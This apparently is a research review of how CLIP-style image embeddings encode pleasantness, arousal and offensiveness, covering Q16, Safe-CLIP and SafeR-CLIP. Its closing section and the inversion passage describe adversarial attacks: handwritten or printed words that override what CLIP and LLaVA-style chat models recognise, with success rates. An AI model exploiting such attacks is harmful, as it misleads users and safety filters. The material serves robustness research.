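The regression weights the coordinates to fit the ratings, so R² can be high even if valence plays a minor part in how CLIP arranges pictures. Yonekura and colleagues therefore also ran tests without fitting. For each picture, they averaged the ratings of the five pictures with the most similar CLIP vectors, excluding other photographs of the same place.

For valence, the average rating of similar places correlated with the picture's own rating at .914, and its average error was 0.26 points on the seven-point scale. The correlation was .877 for the vision transformer trained on category labels and .837 for ResNet50. Squaring .914 gives about 84%, which is close to the regression's 86.5%, though the two measures aren't quite the same. So looking up similar places estimates how pleasant a place looks almost as well as fitting a regression with 512 weights.

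For arousal, however, CLIP's neighbours gave a correlation of only .799, no better than the .805 of the vision transformer without captions. That correlation explains 64% of the variance, far below the regression's 81%. CLIP's vectors evidently contain a good deal of information about arousal that has little effect on which pictures are close together.

Across the whole collection the link is much weaker. For nearly all of the roughly 1.2 million pairs of pictures, the team compared the distance between their vectors (one minus the cosine) with the difference between their ratings. For valence, the rank correlation was .339 with CLIP and .262 with the vision transformer. For arousal, it was about .20 with both. Low values are to be expected, because a temple garden and a brightly lit café can be equally pleasant and look nothing alike. CLIP seems to arrange these pictures mainly by the kind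 of place they show, and places of the same kind tend to be about equally pleasant.

The results also depend on the pictures. The team compared EMOIS with OASIS using Moran's I, a statistic that is near 1 if pictures have ratings similar to those of their nearest neighbours and near 0 if there is no relation. For valence it was .815 in EMOIS and .700 in OASIS, but for arousal it was .566 in EMOIS and .740 in OASIS. This is probably because OASIS contains violent, sexual and threatening scenes, which are very arousing and easy to tell apart from the rest, whereas a room may be stimulating because of a mixture of subtler features. The researchers call this explanation speculative, since the two collections also differ in their raters and in the spread of their ratings. A lot of research relies on OASIS alone, including checks on the association tests for social bias, and its results about arousal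 may not hold for more ordinary pictures.

The team did not report fitting the regression on EMOIS and testing it on OASIS, which would have directly tested whether the two collections share a valence direction.

### Models trained without captions

Conwell and colleagues investigated how much of people's response to a picture can be predicted from vision alone. They tested 180 networks, 160 of them trained only on images. They used the valence and arousal ratings from OASIS, beauty ratings of the same pictures from another 751 people, and beauty ratings of a second collection of just over 500 artworks, faces, landscapes and buildings.

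They took the activations of every layer of every network and, where a layer had very many, compressed them to 5,830 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between pictures. They then fitted a ridge regression on all pictures except one, predicted the rating of that one, and repeated this for every picture. For each network they reported the best layer, which makes the scores slightly too high. Their main measure is the share of variance explained after allowing for noise in the ratings:

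$$\frac{r(\hat v, v)^2}{r_{split}^2}$$

The numerator is the squared correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and $r_{split}$ is the correlation between the average ratings from two halves of the raters, corrected for the size of the halves.

The 72 networks trained to recognise objects in ImageNet explained on average 45% of this variance for valence, 51% for arousal and 57% for beauty in OASIS. Arousal was easier to predict than valence, which fits the pattern in the neighbour analysis but is the opposite of the result for built spaces. The best network trained on images alone averaged 73% across the four sets of ratings. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the EMOIS figures, which aren't adjusted for noise.

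The average object-recognition network came closer to the group's ratings than 78% of individual raters did for arousal and 74% for beauty, but only 17% for valence. The 17% is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that the correlation between one rater and the rest of the group averaged .643 for valence, which is lower than the networks' .663. The networks predict a group's ratings much better than an individual's. When the researchers fitted regressions to one rater at a time, the correlation for valence averaged only .40, and people with unusual tastes tended to be harder to predict.

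Comparisons between the networks suggest why captions aren't necessary. Networks with random weights did far worse than trained ones, so the architecture alone can't explain the result. Human labels don't seem to matter much either. The 22 networks trained on ImageNet pictures without labels predicted the ratings as well as those trained with labels, with average correlations of .688 and .685. Conwell and colleagues point out that networks trained without labels may still form categories of their own.

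Learning to recognise what a picture shows does seem to matter. The survey included 24 networks with the same architecture, trained on the same 4.5 million indoor scenes but for different tasks, such as detecting edges or estimating depth. The two trained to recognise objects and scenes predicted every set of ratings best. In the ImageNet networks, the deepest layers usually predicted the ratings best, and the correlation rose by about .42 from the first layer to the last.

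The simplest explanation is that average ratings depend mostly on what is in the picture. OASIS images range from a concentration camp to a puppy in a coffee pot, and any network that can tell these apart has most of the information a regression needs to predict the ratings. Subtler differences may help too. Conwell and colleagues mention the theory that even everyday objects have slight valences, and that a good model of the visual world would contain statistical proxies for the value of things.

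### How much do captions add?

In EMOIS, the vision transformer trained on category labels leaves 0.224 of the variance in valence unexplained, and CLIP leaves 0.135:

$$\frac{0.224-0.135}{0.224}\approx 0.40$$

So switching to CLIP removes about 40% of the remaining error. For arousal, the error falls from 0.255 to 0.193, or about 24%. The advantage is even larger in the survey by Conwell and colleagues, where the best CLIP model explained 87% of the variance that wasn't noise, compared with 73% for the best network trained on images alone. That cuts the unexplained part roughly in half.

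Not all of this can be credited to language. Switching from ResNet50 to the vision transformer, both trained without captions, removes 24% of the unexplained valence variance in EMOIS. CLIP was also trained on 400 million images, while the best purely visual network in the survey was trained on 14 million and most of the others on little more than one million.

Nine models from Facebook allow a fairer comparison because they all learned from the same image collection. They come in three sizes, each trained with three methods: images only, captions only, or both. The images-only method, SimCLR, trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. Compared with SimCLR, training on captions raised the share of explained variance by about 4 percentage points for the small model and 5 for the large one, but made no significant difference for the middle size.

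Training with both methods gave the best results at every size. The large model scored 12 points higher with both methods than with captions alone, and OpenAI's large CLIP model scored another 12 points higher. The paper prints identical figures and intervals for these two gains, so one may be a copying error. If both are correct, much of CLIP's lead comes from its larger and more varied collection of pictures, and the captions account for less of the 40% than it appears.

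Captions could still matter for two reasons. Their effect may grow with the amount of data, and the comparison included no images-only network trained on CLIP's 400 million pictures. Captions may also contain something very close to ratings. Conwell and colleagues point out that a caption like "a picture of a beautiful sunset" directly describes how people feel about the scene. Training a model on captions without such words could show how much they contribute, but outsiders can't do this for CLIP itself because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data.

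### Does the regression find valence or scene content?

Suppose CLIP represents several kinds of content, such as plants, daylight and rust, and that each has its own direction $u_k$. Suppose also that people's ratings are roughly a weighted sum of these, with a positive weight $m_k$ for plants and a negative one for rust. Then

$$v \approx \sum_k m_k\,(u_k\cdot f) = \Big(\sum_k m_k u_k\Big)\cdot f$$

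The regression would return the sum in brackets as its "valence direction" and predict the ratings very well, although nothing in CLIP represents pleasantness itself. The judgment of what is pleasant would be in the weights $m_k$, which come from the human raters.

Valence in a picture is partly a summary of its content, since people judge pictures by their content too. But a content summary and a general evaluation lead to different predictions. A summary fitted on rooms has no weight for anything that never occurs in rooms, so it should fail on pictures of animals or injuries, while a general evaluation should carry over to them.

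A few visible properties do not seem to be enough to predict pleasantness. *AffectCity* (2026) used three machine-measured properties of building façades (complexity, transparency and material) to predict how people felt about them. Together they accounted for 2.4% of the variation in valence and 0.2% in arousal. People's own impression of how natural the material looked was related to valence, so the machine measurements may have missed what mattered. These figures can't be compared directly with the 86.5% for EMOIS because the study used different pictures.

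Another possible explanation is a contrast between nature and artefacts. *The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World* reports that the brain's visual system responds most positively to natural scenes and living things, and tends to respond more negatively to human-made objects. A direction for "natural" would therefore probably predict OASIS ratings fairly well. This contrast could hardly explain the results for EMOIS, where every picture shows a built space, although some include potted plants or greenery.

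Broad categories also don't fully explain the predictions. In the second collection used by Conwell and colleagues, the ImageNet networks predicted the beauty of faces with an average correlation of .88. These pictures all show faces, so the networks must be using differences between faces.

Yet these finer differences don't form a general evaluation that applies to all kinds of pictures. Conwell and colleagues fitted regressions to the beauty ratings of one group of pictures and tested them on others. Regressions fitted on landscapes in one collection predicted the ratings of landscapes in another with a correlation of about .45, in both directions. A regression fitted on the second collection's landscapes reached .31 on average across the categories of OASIS. One fitted on faces reached only .055, so the features of these networks that predict which faces people find beautiful are almost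 no help in predicting the beauty of a lake or a dog.

This is the best evidence available, and it favours the view that a valence direction is mostly a detailed summary of image content, with some overlap between similar kinds of scene. But it concerns beauty rather than valence, and the networks were trained without captions. The captions CLIP was trained on use "beautiful" for both faces and lakes, which could give CLIP a more general direction. The test would be easy to repeat with CLIP and valence ratings.

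### The same face, and no objects at all

Another way to separate valence from content is to keep the content fixed and change only the emotion. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper mainly about language models, includes a small early test of this kind with CLIP, using pictures of one cartoon character, Mery, with a neutral face or one of six expressions. The test concerns the emotion on the face, not how the viewer feels.

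The researchers fitted each direction with 512 pictures. Their standard procedure pairs the examples, subtracts one activation vector from the other in each pair, and takes the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component). It uses labels only to decide which end of the direction represents the emotion. The researchers then tested each direction on 128 pictures.

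| Expression | Accuracy against neutral |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 74.2% |
| Fear | 73.4% |
| Anger | 72.7% |
| Surprise | 68.8% |
| Sadness | 61.7% |
| Disgust | 60.9% |

The paper doesn't give a chance level. If half of the test pictures were neutral, guessing would score 50% on average. But each figure is for the best of 12 layers, and the paper doesn't mention using separate pictures to choose the layer. With 128 pictures, a guesser's score has a standard error of 4.4 points, so the best of 12 independent guessers would score about 57% on average and would reach 60.9% about one time in ten. The layers aren't independent, so the true chance is lower, but the results for disgust and sadness are still weak evidence. The results for happiness, fear and anger are well above what luck would produce.

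Choosing the best layer inflates the scores, but using the first principal component of the differences between pictures as the direction probably lowers them. Those differences may vary most with the tilt of the head, and then the component would capture tilt instead of emotion. A probe fitted to the labels could do better. The test also uses only one character, Mery, so it doesn't show whether anger lies along the same direction for anyone else. Others have added or removed emotion vectors in generative models, but the researchers here only read the directions in CLIP.

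In *Decoding Emotions in Abstract Art*, Widhoelzl and Takmaz (2024) tested CLIP on 901 abstract pictures from a collection that excludes anything with identifiable objects. Annotators had looked at four pictures at a time and chosen the one that most evoked a given emotion. Each picture's label was the emotion they had chosen it for most often, out of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. These labels hide a lot of disagreement. One painting that annotators picked five times for anger and three times for fear is labelled "anger".

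CLIP did poorly in zero-shot classification. With single-word prompts such as "anger", the smaller of two models chose the correct label about 11% of the time, well below the 20% expected from guessing among five labels. With prompts written for art, such as "an image that conveys a profound sense of melancholy", the larger model reached 29.1%. Widhoelzl and Takmaz describe this as slightly above chance, but 35.4% of the pictures were labeled "disgust", so always answering "disgust" would have beaten every version of CLIP they tried.

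The embedding contains more information than these prompts can extract. With the smaller model, prompts reached at most 24.7% accuracy, but predicting each picture's label from the ten most similar pictures in a training set reached 47.5%, about 12 points above always answering "disgust". The paper nevertheless concludes that there is no convincing evidence that CLIP reliably encodes the emotions these pictures evoke. That seems a little too strong given the 47.5%, but this accuracy still falls well short of the results for built spaces, where a similar method almost matched the regression.

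CLIP's mistakes suggest that it relies on colour when a picture contains no objects. Widhoelzl and Takmaz counted how often each picture's dominant colour occurred with each emotion. CLIP's labels followed textbook associations, such as red with anger, more closely than the human labels did. Annotators, for instance, chose blue pictures more often for happiness than for sadness. People presumably also responded to shapes, lines and composition. CLIP could use these too, but a prompt naming an emotion may not lead it to do so.

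Ratings of art aren't necessarily hard to predict from an embedding. In the survey by Conwell and colleagues, the best CLIP model explained 92% of the non-noise variance in beauty ratings of artworks, and the best ImageNet network explained 62%. However, the raters agreed so little about art that the intervals around both figures are very wide and overlap. The collection also included works that weren't abstract, so CLIP may have relied on the objects they depicted.

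The five labels may also understate how well CLIP captures valence. Four of them are negative, so mistaking fear for disgust counts as an error even though both are unpleasant. Widhoelzl and Takmaz did not collect pleasantness ratings for the paintings. A regression on such ratings would show whether CLIP still distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant images when they contain nothing recognisable.

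## Does the embedding separate offensive images from acceptable ones?

CLIP's vectors separate offensive photographs from acceptable ones when the cases are clear-cut. A classifier built on frozen CLIP vectors can tell photographs that people rate as immoral from those they rate as moral about 96% of the time. The regressions on pleasantness don't test this, because a picture can be unpleasant without being offensive. But the classifier also flags spiders and gas masks, and the moral ratings it relies on come from people in the United States and at one Australian university.

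### Two learned prompts

Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, named their classifier Q16 after the sixteenth question in a standard questionnaire for people who publish datasets. The question is whether the data "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". This is hard to answer by hand. For example, the makers of one collection of 12 million images checked 50,000 of them and found one picture with nudity.

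Schramowski and colleagues took their labels from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID). They counted a photograph as inappropriate if its average moral rating was below 2.5 and as acceptable if it was above 3.5. This gave 962 inappropriate and 712 acceptable photographs, and left out the 1,267 in between.

The first test was zero-shot classification with prompts of the form "This image is about something negative". Of the four pairs of labels tested, "positive" and "negative" worked best, ahead of "moral" and "immoral". Classification was about as accurate as a linear probe on a network trained on ImageNet, but much better for one class than the other.

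The next step was prompt tuning. Both encoders stay frozen, and the vectors of the two sentences become free parameters, $z_{bad}$ and $z_{ok}$, which gradient descent adjusts to minimise

$$L=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\log\frac{e^{\cos(x,\,z_{y})}}{e^{\cos(x,\,z_{bad})}+e^{\cos(x,\,z_{ok})}}$$

Here x is the CLIP vector of a picture in the batch X, and $z_y$ is the prompt vector for that picture's rated class. The loss falls when a picture moves closer to its own class's vector than to the other one. A new picture then gets the class of the nearer vector. If all vectors have length 1, this means that Q16 flags a picture when

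$$x\cdot(z_{bad}-z_{ok})>0$$

So Q16 is a linear probe in another form, and the two tuned vectors no longer correspond to any sentence.

| Encoder | Pre-training | What they fitted to SMID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k | linear probe | 78.4% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k | whole network | 80.8% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-21k (larger) | linear probe | 82.1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-21k (larger) | whole network | 85.0% |
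| ResNet50 | CLIP | two prompt vectors | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | two prompt vectors | 94.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | two prompt vectors | 96.3% |

The probe misclassifies 9.4% of images when it uses CLIP's encoder, compared with 17.9% when it uses the same type of encoder trained on the larger ImageNet collection, although CLIP was also trained on far more images. These figures are averages over ten splits of the images. Always answering "inappropriate" would be correct 57% of the time.

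The best evidence that CLIP had already learned the distinction is that the vision transformers passed 90% after tuning on only 60 rated pictures, 4% of the training set. Schramowski and colleagues also plotted CLIP's vectors for the SMID pictures before any tuning. The second principal component (the direction of second-largest variation) roughly divided moral from immoral pictures. They saw no clear division in the vectors of an ImageNet network. They judged both plots by eye.

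The 96% figure needs a large caveat because the training and test sets both excluded the 43% of SMID pictures with middling ratings. Those pictures are the difficult cases, and a random photograph from the web is more likely to resemble them than to resemble the extremes.

### What Q16 flagged in large collections

Schramowski and colleagues then ran Q16 on ImageNet and OpenImages, two datasets used to train vision models. For this run, they tuned the prompts with a stricter definition of inappropriate, an average rating below 1.5. Q16 flagged 40,501 of 1.33 million images in ImageNet (3.0%) and 43,395 of 1.74 million in OpenImages (2.5%).

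They don't report how many of the flagged images were in fact offensive. A 3% false alarm rate on harmless pictures would produce about 40,000 flags in ImageNet, so the totals alone are weak evidence of precision. The largest groups of flagged ImageNet pictures were gas masks (797), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725). Ticks (554) and spiders (397) were also flagged. A spider might cause anxiety, which Question 16 mentions, but few people would want a warning about it in a collection of animal photographs.

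Q16's rarer finds were more useful. It flagged swastikas in pictures labelled "mailbag", Ku Klux Klan robes in one labelled "drum", a blood-stained bathtub, obscene writing on a pay phone, and dead or caged animals. It also found misogynistic pictures that an earlier manual search had missed. In OpenImages, it flagged a picture of US soldiers posing with dead bodies at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Human annotators had already drawn boxes on that picture and labelled it "person", "man", "clothing" and "human face".

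This is a good result for a tool that shortens the list of pictures a person has to check, which is how Schramowski and colleagues recommend using it. They advise against deleting pictures based on its output alone. A captioning model used the word "zombie" to describe some OpenImages pictures of costumes and make-up, but also many of real injuries.

### Whose standard does the direction encode?

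The direction $z_{bad}-z_{ok}$ comes from fitting average ratings, so it depends on who gave them. Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018), in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, report more than 820,000 judgements, or about 35 per picture on each of eight scales. According to Schramowski and colleagues, the raters were in the United States and at the University of Melbourne. Another 476 people, mainly American and about 10% from India, had chosen most of the pictures by searching Wikimedia Commons and Flickr for images of moral concepts.

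Averaging also removes the pictures on which people disagree most. If half the raters find a picture of a protest admirable and half find it disgraceful, its average lands in the middle, and Q16's cut-offs discard it as neutral. Disagreement over SMID pictures varies enough to be useful in experiments. *Predictive cues elicit a liminal confirmation bias in the moral evaluation* describes an experiment at Kyushu University in Japan for which the researchers chose pictures partly by how widely their moral ratings had varied in a preliminary study. Q16 still has to classify contested pictures as offensive or acceptable, but it learned only from pictures with averages far from the middle, so its high accuracy doesn't show which side it takes on the contested ones.

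Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge most of this, writing that the classifier may mainly reflect the annotators' moral views, that norms change over time, and that other cultures may judge different images offensive. CLIP also adds a standard learned from its training captions, and the effect is presumably large because only 60 pictures were rated.

Another problem is that one axis represents many kinds of wrong. SMID covers more than 50 concepts, including harm, inequality, degradation and exploitation. Crone and colleagues had people rate each picture's relevance to five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity) rather than assign it to one category, because different kinds of moral content tend to occur together. Q16 uses only the single moral score. A news photograph of a massacre, a racist symbol and a pornographic poster can therefore get the same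 value, although a newspaper, a school and an art museum would each want to treat them differently. Q16's axis combines even more kinds of content than CLIP's "toxic" neuron, which responds to hate speech and sexual content. Schramowski and colleagues suggest running Q16 alongside separate detectors for faces and pornography.

The direction may mostly measure valence rather than anything specifically moral. "Positive" and "negative" work better as prompts than "moral" and "immoral", and the flags for ticks and spiders seem to reflect dislike or fear more than condemnation. SMID could settle this because it has separate ratings of valence and wrongness for every picture. One could fit a direction to each rating and check whether the wrongness direction still predicts anything among pictures of equal valence, but the Q16 paper doesn't include this comparison.

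### Moving unsafe inputs next to safe ones

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) tried to retrain CLIP so that it would not distinguish offensive content, by giving an unsafe picture or sentence nearly the same vector as a harmless one about a similar scene. A search for a violent picture would then return a peaceful one.

The ViSU dataset has 165,000 sets, each containing a safe picture, its caption, an unsafe picture and an unsafe caption. The safe pictures and captions come from the COCO collection. A Llama 2 language model, fine-tuned on 100 hand-checked examples, rewrote each caption to include something from a list of 20 categories, such as hate, nudity, blood, theft or weapons. An image generator then illustrated the rewritten caption. In a check, 20 people judged 89.6% of the unsafe captions to be unsafe, but only 73.2% of the unsafe pictures.

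Write T and V for the text and image encoders during retraining, and $T_0$ and $V_0$ for frozen copies of the originals. Two of the four loss terms are

$$L_{redirect}=-\cos\big(T(t^*),T_0(t)\big)-\cos\big(V(v^*),V_0(v)\big)$$

$$L_{preserve}=-\cos\big(T(t),T_0(t)\big)-\cos\big(V(v),V_0(v)\big)$$

averaged over the batch. The first pulls unsafe inputs towards the original positions of their safe partners, and the second keeps safe inputs where they were. The other two terms are contrastive losses like the one CLIP learned from. One treats an unsafe caption and the safe picture as a true pair, and likewise an unsafe picture and the safe caption. The other uses the ordinary safe pairs.

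Poppi and colleagues tested Safe-CLIP by using unsafe captions to search a mixture of safe and unsafe pictures. The original CLIP ranked the matching safe picture first for 2.0% of captions, and Safe-CLIP did so for 8.0%. When they used unsafe pictures to search for safe captions, the rate rose from 4.5% to 19.1%. Safe-CLIP was also slightly better at matching safe pictures to their captions, at 45.3% compared with 39.8%, probably because the retraining used the same kind of captions.

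They also put the retrained text encoder into the image generator Stable Diffusion. On a set of prompts collected from users, the share of generated images classified as unsafe fell from 35.7% to 22.2%. The classifiers were a nudity detector and Q16, so this evaluation also depends partly on the standard of SMID's raters.

In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) found that Safe-CLIP had lost much of its general ability in the process. They attribute the loss to two choices. The first is training on ViSU's pairs, many of which match badly. For example, the safe counterpart of one unsafe caption about a man stealing from a cash register is about a snowboarder, so the training moves theft towards snowboarding in the embedding. The second is the contrastive loss, which pushes an unsafe input away from every other safe caption in the batch, including captions that would suit it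 better.

Their version first replaces the safe partner with the safe caption $\hat t$ that is closest to the unsafe one in the original CLIP. It then replaces the contrastive redirection term with

$$\log\Big(1+e^{\,\cos(V(v^*),\,T_0(t^*))-\cos(V(v^*),\,T_0(\hat t))}\Big)$$

and a mirrored term for text. This only asks that the unsafe picture be closer to the safe caption than to its own unsafe one, and leaves the other captions alone. The training also begins with the closest pairs and adds harder ones later.

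The table gives results on NSFWCaps, a set of 1,000 more closely matched pairs that Yousaf and colleagues built. It also gives average zero-shot accuracy on 11 ordinary classification tasks. Yousaf and colleagues did all the retraining themselves.

| Model | Unsafe caption finds safe picture | Unsafe picture finds safe caption | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.8% | 7.9% | 74.3% |
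| CLIP retrained on safe pairs only | 4.6% | 13.1% | 67.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 35.4% | 47.1% | 52.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 79.5% | 72.3% | 60.2% |

Yousaf and colleagues emphasise that SafeR-CLIP recovers 8 points of the accuracy lost with Safe-CLIP. But retraining on ViSU's safe pairs without redirection already lowers accuracy by 7 points, as the second row of the table shows. So about half of SafeR-CLIP's 14-point loss comes from retraining on a narrow dataset, and the other half from moving the unsafe content. For Safe-CLIP, redirection accounts for about 15 of the 22 points lost. On SigLIP, a newer image-text model, Safe-CLIP's method reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 71.3%, while SafeR-CLIP's reduced it to 76.6%.

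This success is some evidence that the original embedding separates unsafe content from safe content, but weaker evidence than Q16. To move unsafe inputs and leave similar safe ones in place, the retrained encoders must distinguish them somewhere in their layers. Poppi and colleagues say their method wouldn't work on a model that hadn't already learned unsafe concepts, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. With 165,000 examples and small changes throughout both encoders, the retraining could also have taught the model new distinctions. The method also doesn't require unsafe content to lie along one direction of the original embedding. If the content did lie along one direction, subtracting that direction should remove much of it while changing little else.

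ViSU's safe pictures are all photographs, and its unsafe pictures all come from one image generator, so the image encoder could also lower its loss through a shortcut, by learning to redirect anything that looks generated. NSFWCaps has the same weakness, since its unsafe pictures are generated too.

Tests with real unsafe photographs are therefore more convincing. Poppi and colleagues used such photographs to search a mix of harmless and unsafe captions. With nude pictures, the share of searches that returned an unsafe caption fell from 65.6% to 28.8%, but with SMID's immoral pictures it fell only from 41.4% to 34.5%. (They report a drop of more than 30 points for every source, which doesn't match the SMID figures.) When Yousaf and colleagues ran a test of the same design, the original CLIP returned unsafe captions for 96.3% of the SMID pictures, Safe-CLIP for 14.2% and SafeR-CLIP for 3.1%.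 The starting values are so far apart that the two set-ups must differ in an important way. The methods work on photographs in both papers, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation, but it's uncertain how well they work on immoral content other than nudity.

### Harmless prompts and sexual pictures

Even if the embedding cleanly separated offensive pictures from acceptable ones, offensive pictures could still match harmless prompts. The inversion study by Kazemi and colleagues gives an extreme example. The safety checker flagged pictures they optimised to match "A beautiful landscape", "The map of the African continent" and "A scientist conducting groundbreaking research".

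The geometry makes this less mysterious. Let p be the prompt's vector and u a direction for sexual content at right angles to it, both of length 1. A picture's vector x, also of length 1, can be written as

$$x = a\,p + b\,u + r,\qquad a^2+b^2+\lVert r\rVert^2=1$$

where r is everything else in the picture. The similarity to the prompt is a, whatever the value of b. If a is 0.3, then $a^2$ is only 0.09, and 91% of the squared length is left for b and r. An optimiser that is only trying to raise a has no reason to keep b low, and if u leans even slightly towards p, it has a reason to raise it.

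For names of celebrities, the results depended heavily on gender. Kazemi and colleagues made 100 pictures for each of nine names with three models of the same architecture, and counted how many the safety checker flagged. Adding up their counts gives these shares:

| Training data | Five women | Four men |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 66% | 14% |
| LAION-400M | 37% | 11% |
| LAION-2B | 17% | 11% |

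Nearly all of the improvement with LAION-2B is in the pictures of women. The architecture is the same, so the difference probably comes from the training data, and Kazemi and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's collection contained a lot of sexual material. The effect varies by person. For one actor the count rose from 9 with OpenAI's model to 25 with LAION-2B, and for one actress it was below 10 with both. Nine names are too few to estimate how large the gap would be for women and men in general.

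Optimisation produced all of these pictures, so Kazemi and colleagues also checked an ordinary internet photograph of one actress. They report several sexual words among the 200 words closest to it. This is weak evidence, because their word list has so many obscenities and body parts that 200 words drawn at random would include about 32 of them, and "eyes" and "lips" would be expected for any portrait.

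### When offence depends on picture and words together

Internet memes are a harder case, because a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can be insulting together. For example, "Your cooking looks like this" is insulting over a picture of a rubbish bin but not over a picture of a banquet. If the sentence is changed to "Your cooking looks nothing like this", the reverse is true.

If the embedding simply adds up the contributions of picture and sentence, no direction can separate the two insults from the two compliments. Each meme's score would be a picture part plus a sentence part. The two insults together contain both pictures and both sentences, and so do the two compliments, so the two totals are equal:

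$$s(\text{bin},\text{like})+s(\text{banquet},\text{unlike})=s(\text{banquet},\text{like})+s(\text{bin},\text{unlike})$$

Both insults can't be above a threshold while both compliments are below it.

Many hateful memes have a simpler pattern, in which only one of the four combinations of sentence and picture is hateful. "Time to take out the rubbish" is harmless over a picture of bins and hateful over a picture of refugees, while "Welcome, neighbours" is harmless over both. A single direction can separate the hateful combination from the other three, but only by giving the picture of refugees a higher offence score than the picture of bins with either sentence. Such a classifier would be more likely to flag harmless pictures of the people hateful memes target.

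CLIP's image encoder processes a picture and the writing in it through many nonlinear layers, so it can do more than add their features together. But there are signs that it often fails to capture how things relate. When Kazemi and colleagues inverted the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten", they got an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog. They also cite earlier work in which CLIP, shown a yellow lemon beside a purple aubergine, chose "purple" as the colour of the lemon. Both results suggest that the vectors record which concepts are present better than how they relate, and a meme can be offensive solely because of how its concepts relate.

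Q16's accuracy on SMID doesn't carry over to this problem. Crone and colleagues screened non-photographic images out of SMID, so the pictures that defined Q16's direction would have included few memes, if any. Q16 did find insulting words and gestures in ImageNet, but those are offensive on their own.

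## Do the features hold when the medium, wording or setting changes?

Most of the tests described so far fitted a feature on one kind of picture and checked it on other pictures of the same kind. People who find a snarling dog threatening in a photograph will probably find it threatening in a drawing too, and a note reading "kitten" on the frame won't change their minds. It's unclear whether CLIP's valence features are as stable. Many of the relevant measurements come from object recognition, so applying them to pleasantness or threat is an inference.

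### Drawings and unfamiliar faces

There is little evidence on drawings. The emotion neurons that Goh's team found respond to drawings as well as photographs, and *Representation Engineering* fitted and tested its expression directions on a single cartoon character. Neither result shows that a direction fitted on photographs still works on drawings.

One test would be to fit a regression on the OASIS photographs and apply it unchanged to drawings that people have rated. Both the correlation and R² would matter, because if every drawing scored one point too low, the correlation would stay the same but R² would fall, and so would the accuracy of any classifier with a fixed cut-off. Researchers sometimes assume that a feature carries over. For example, Poppi and colleagues used Q16, which was fitted on photographs, to judge pictures from an image generator.

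Even among photographs of faces, accuracy varies greatly between collections. *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) reports zero-shot scores for OpenAI's CLIP on several sets of facial expressions. The larger model, ViT-L/14, scored between 65% and 69%, depending on the measure, on CK+, a set of expressions recorded in a laboratory. It scored about 29% on JAFFE, which shows Japanese women posing seven expressions, compared with about 14% for guessing. The smaller ViT-B/32 scored between 28% and 38% on CK+ and about 30% on JAFFE, so the larger encoder was much more accurate on CK+ but not on JAFFE.

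A version of the large model adapted to facial expressions reached about 55% on JAFFE, so the photographs do contain usable cues. The two sets differ in people, photography and probably strength of expression, and the scores can't show which of these differences matters. Results for valence and arousal also depend on the collection, as the comparison of EMOIS with OASIS showed.

### Written words that override the picture

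Goh's team reported in 2021 that writing on a picture can change what CLIP recognises in it, and called this a typographic attack. They printed a short text in eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, altering 7% to 8% of the pixels, and counted how often CLIP's top category changed to the one they intended.

| Text added | Intended category | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
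| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

These rates overstate the effect of an average word because the team chose texts that worked well, either by looking for neurons sensitive to particular strings or by trying the names of ImageNet categories.

The classifier in this test was a linear probe on CLIP's image encoder, so the writing had no text prompt to match. The probe had learned "waste container" from photographs, yet the printed word "trash" triggered it. For objects, then, a feature fitted on photographs also responds to printed words, here strongly enough to mislead the classifier. A valence probe fitted on photographs would presumably also react to the word "grief" printed on a picture of a beach. The EMOIS photographs contained no writing, so CLIP's high accuracy on them doesn't show how well it would do on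 a street with a warning sign or graffiti.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on many newer encoders, using less carefully chosen words. They took 1,162 photographs of an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and made a second version of each with the writing covered. The encoder had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, so guessing would score 50%.

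| Encoder | Training data | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | OpenAI's collection | 98.2% | 32.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | CommonPool (medium) | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| SigLIP SO400M (384 pixels) | WebLI | 99.7% | 85.4% |

RN50x4, the model in which Goh's team studied the emotion neurons, labeled the image by the note's text about two times in three. Across 99 encoders, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Larger notes caused bigger losses, and using a larger model did not reduce them. The training data made a big difference, as the two ViT-L/14 rows show. The CommonPool model in the table was trained on far fewer examples and lost no accuracy, probably because it had never learned to recognize written words.

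Chat models that use such encoders can have the same weakness. A small LLaVA model with a CLIP encoder from OpenAI lost 59 points, a LLaVA model with a much larger language model lost 14, and GPT-4o lost less than 3. Westerhoff and colleagues also built a LLaVA model with a more robust image encoder, but it did no better on their test.

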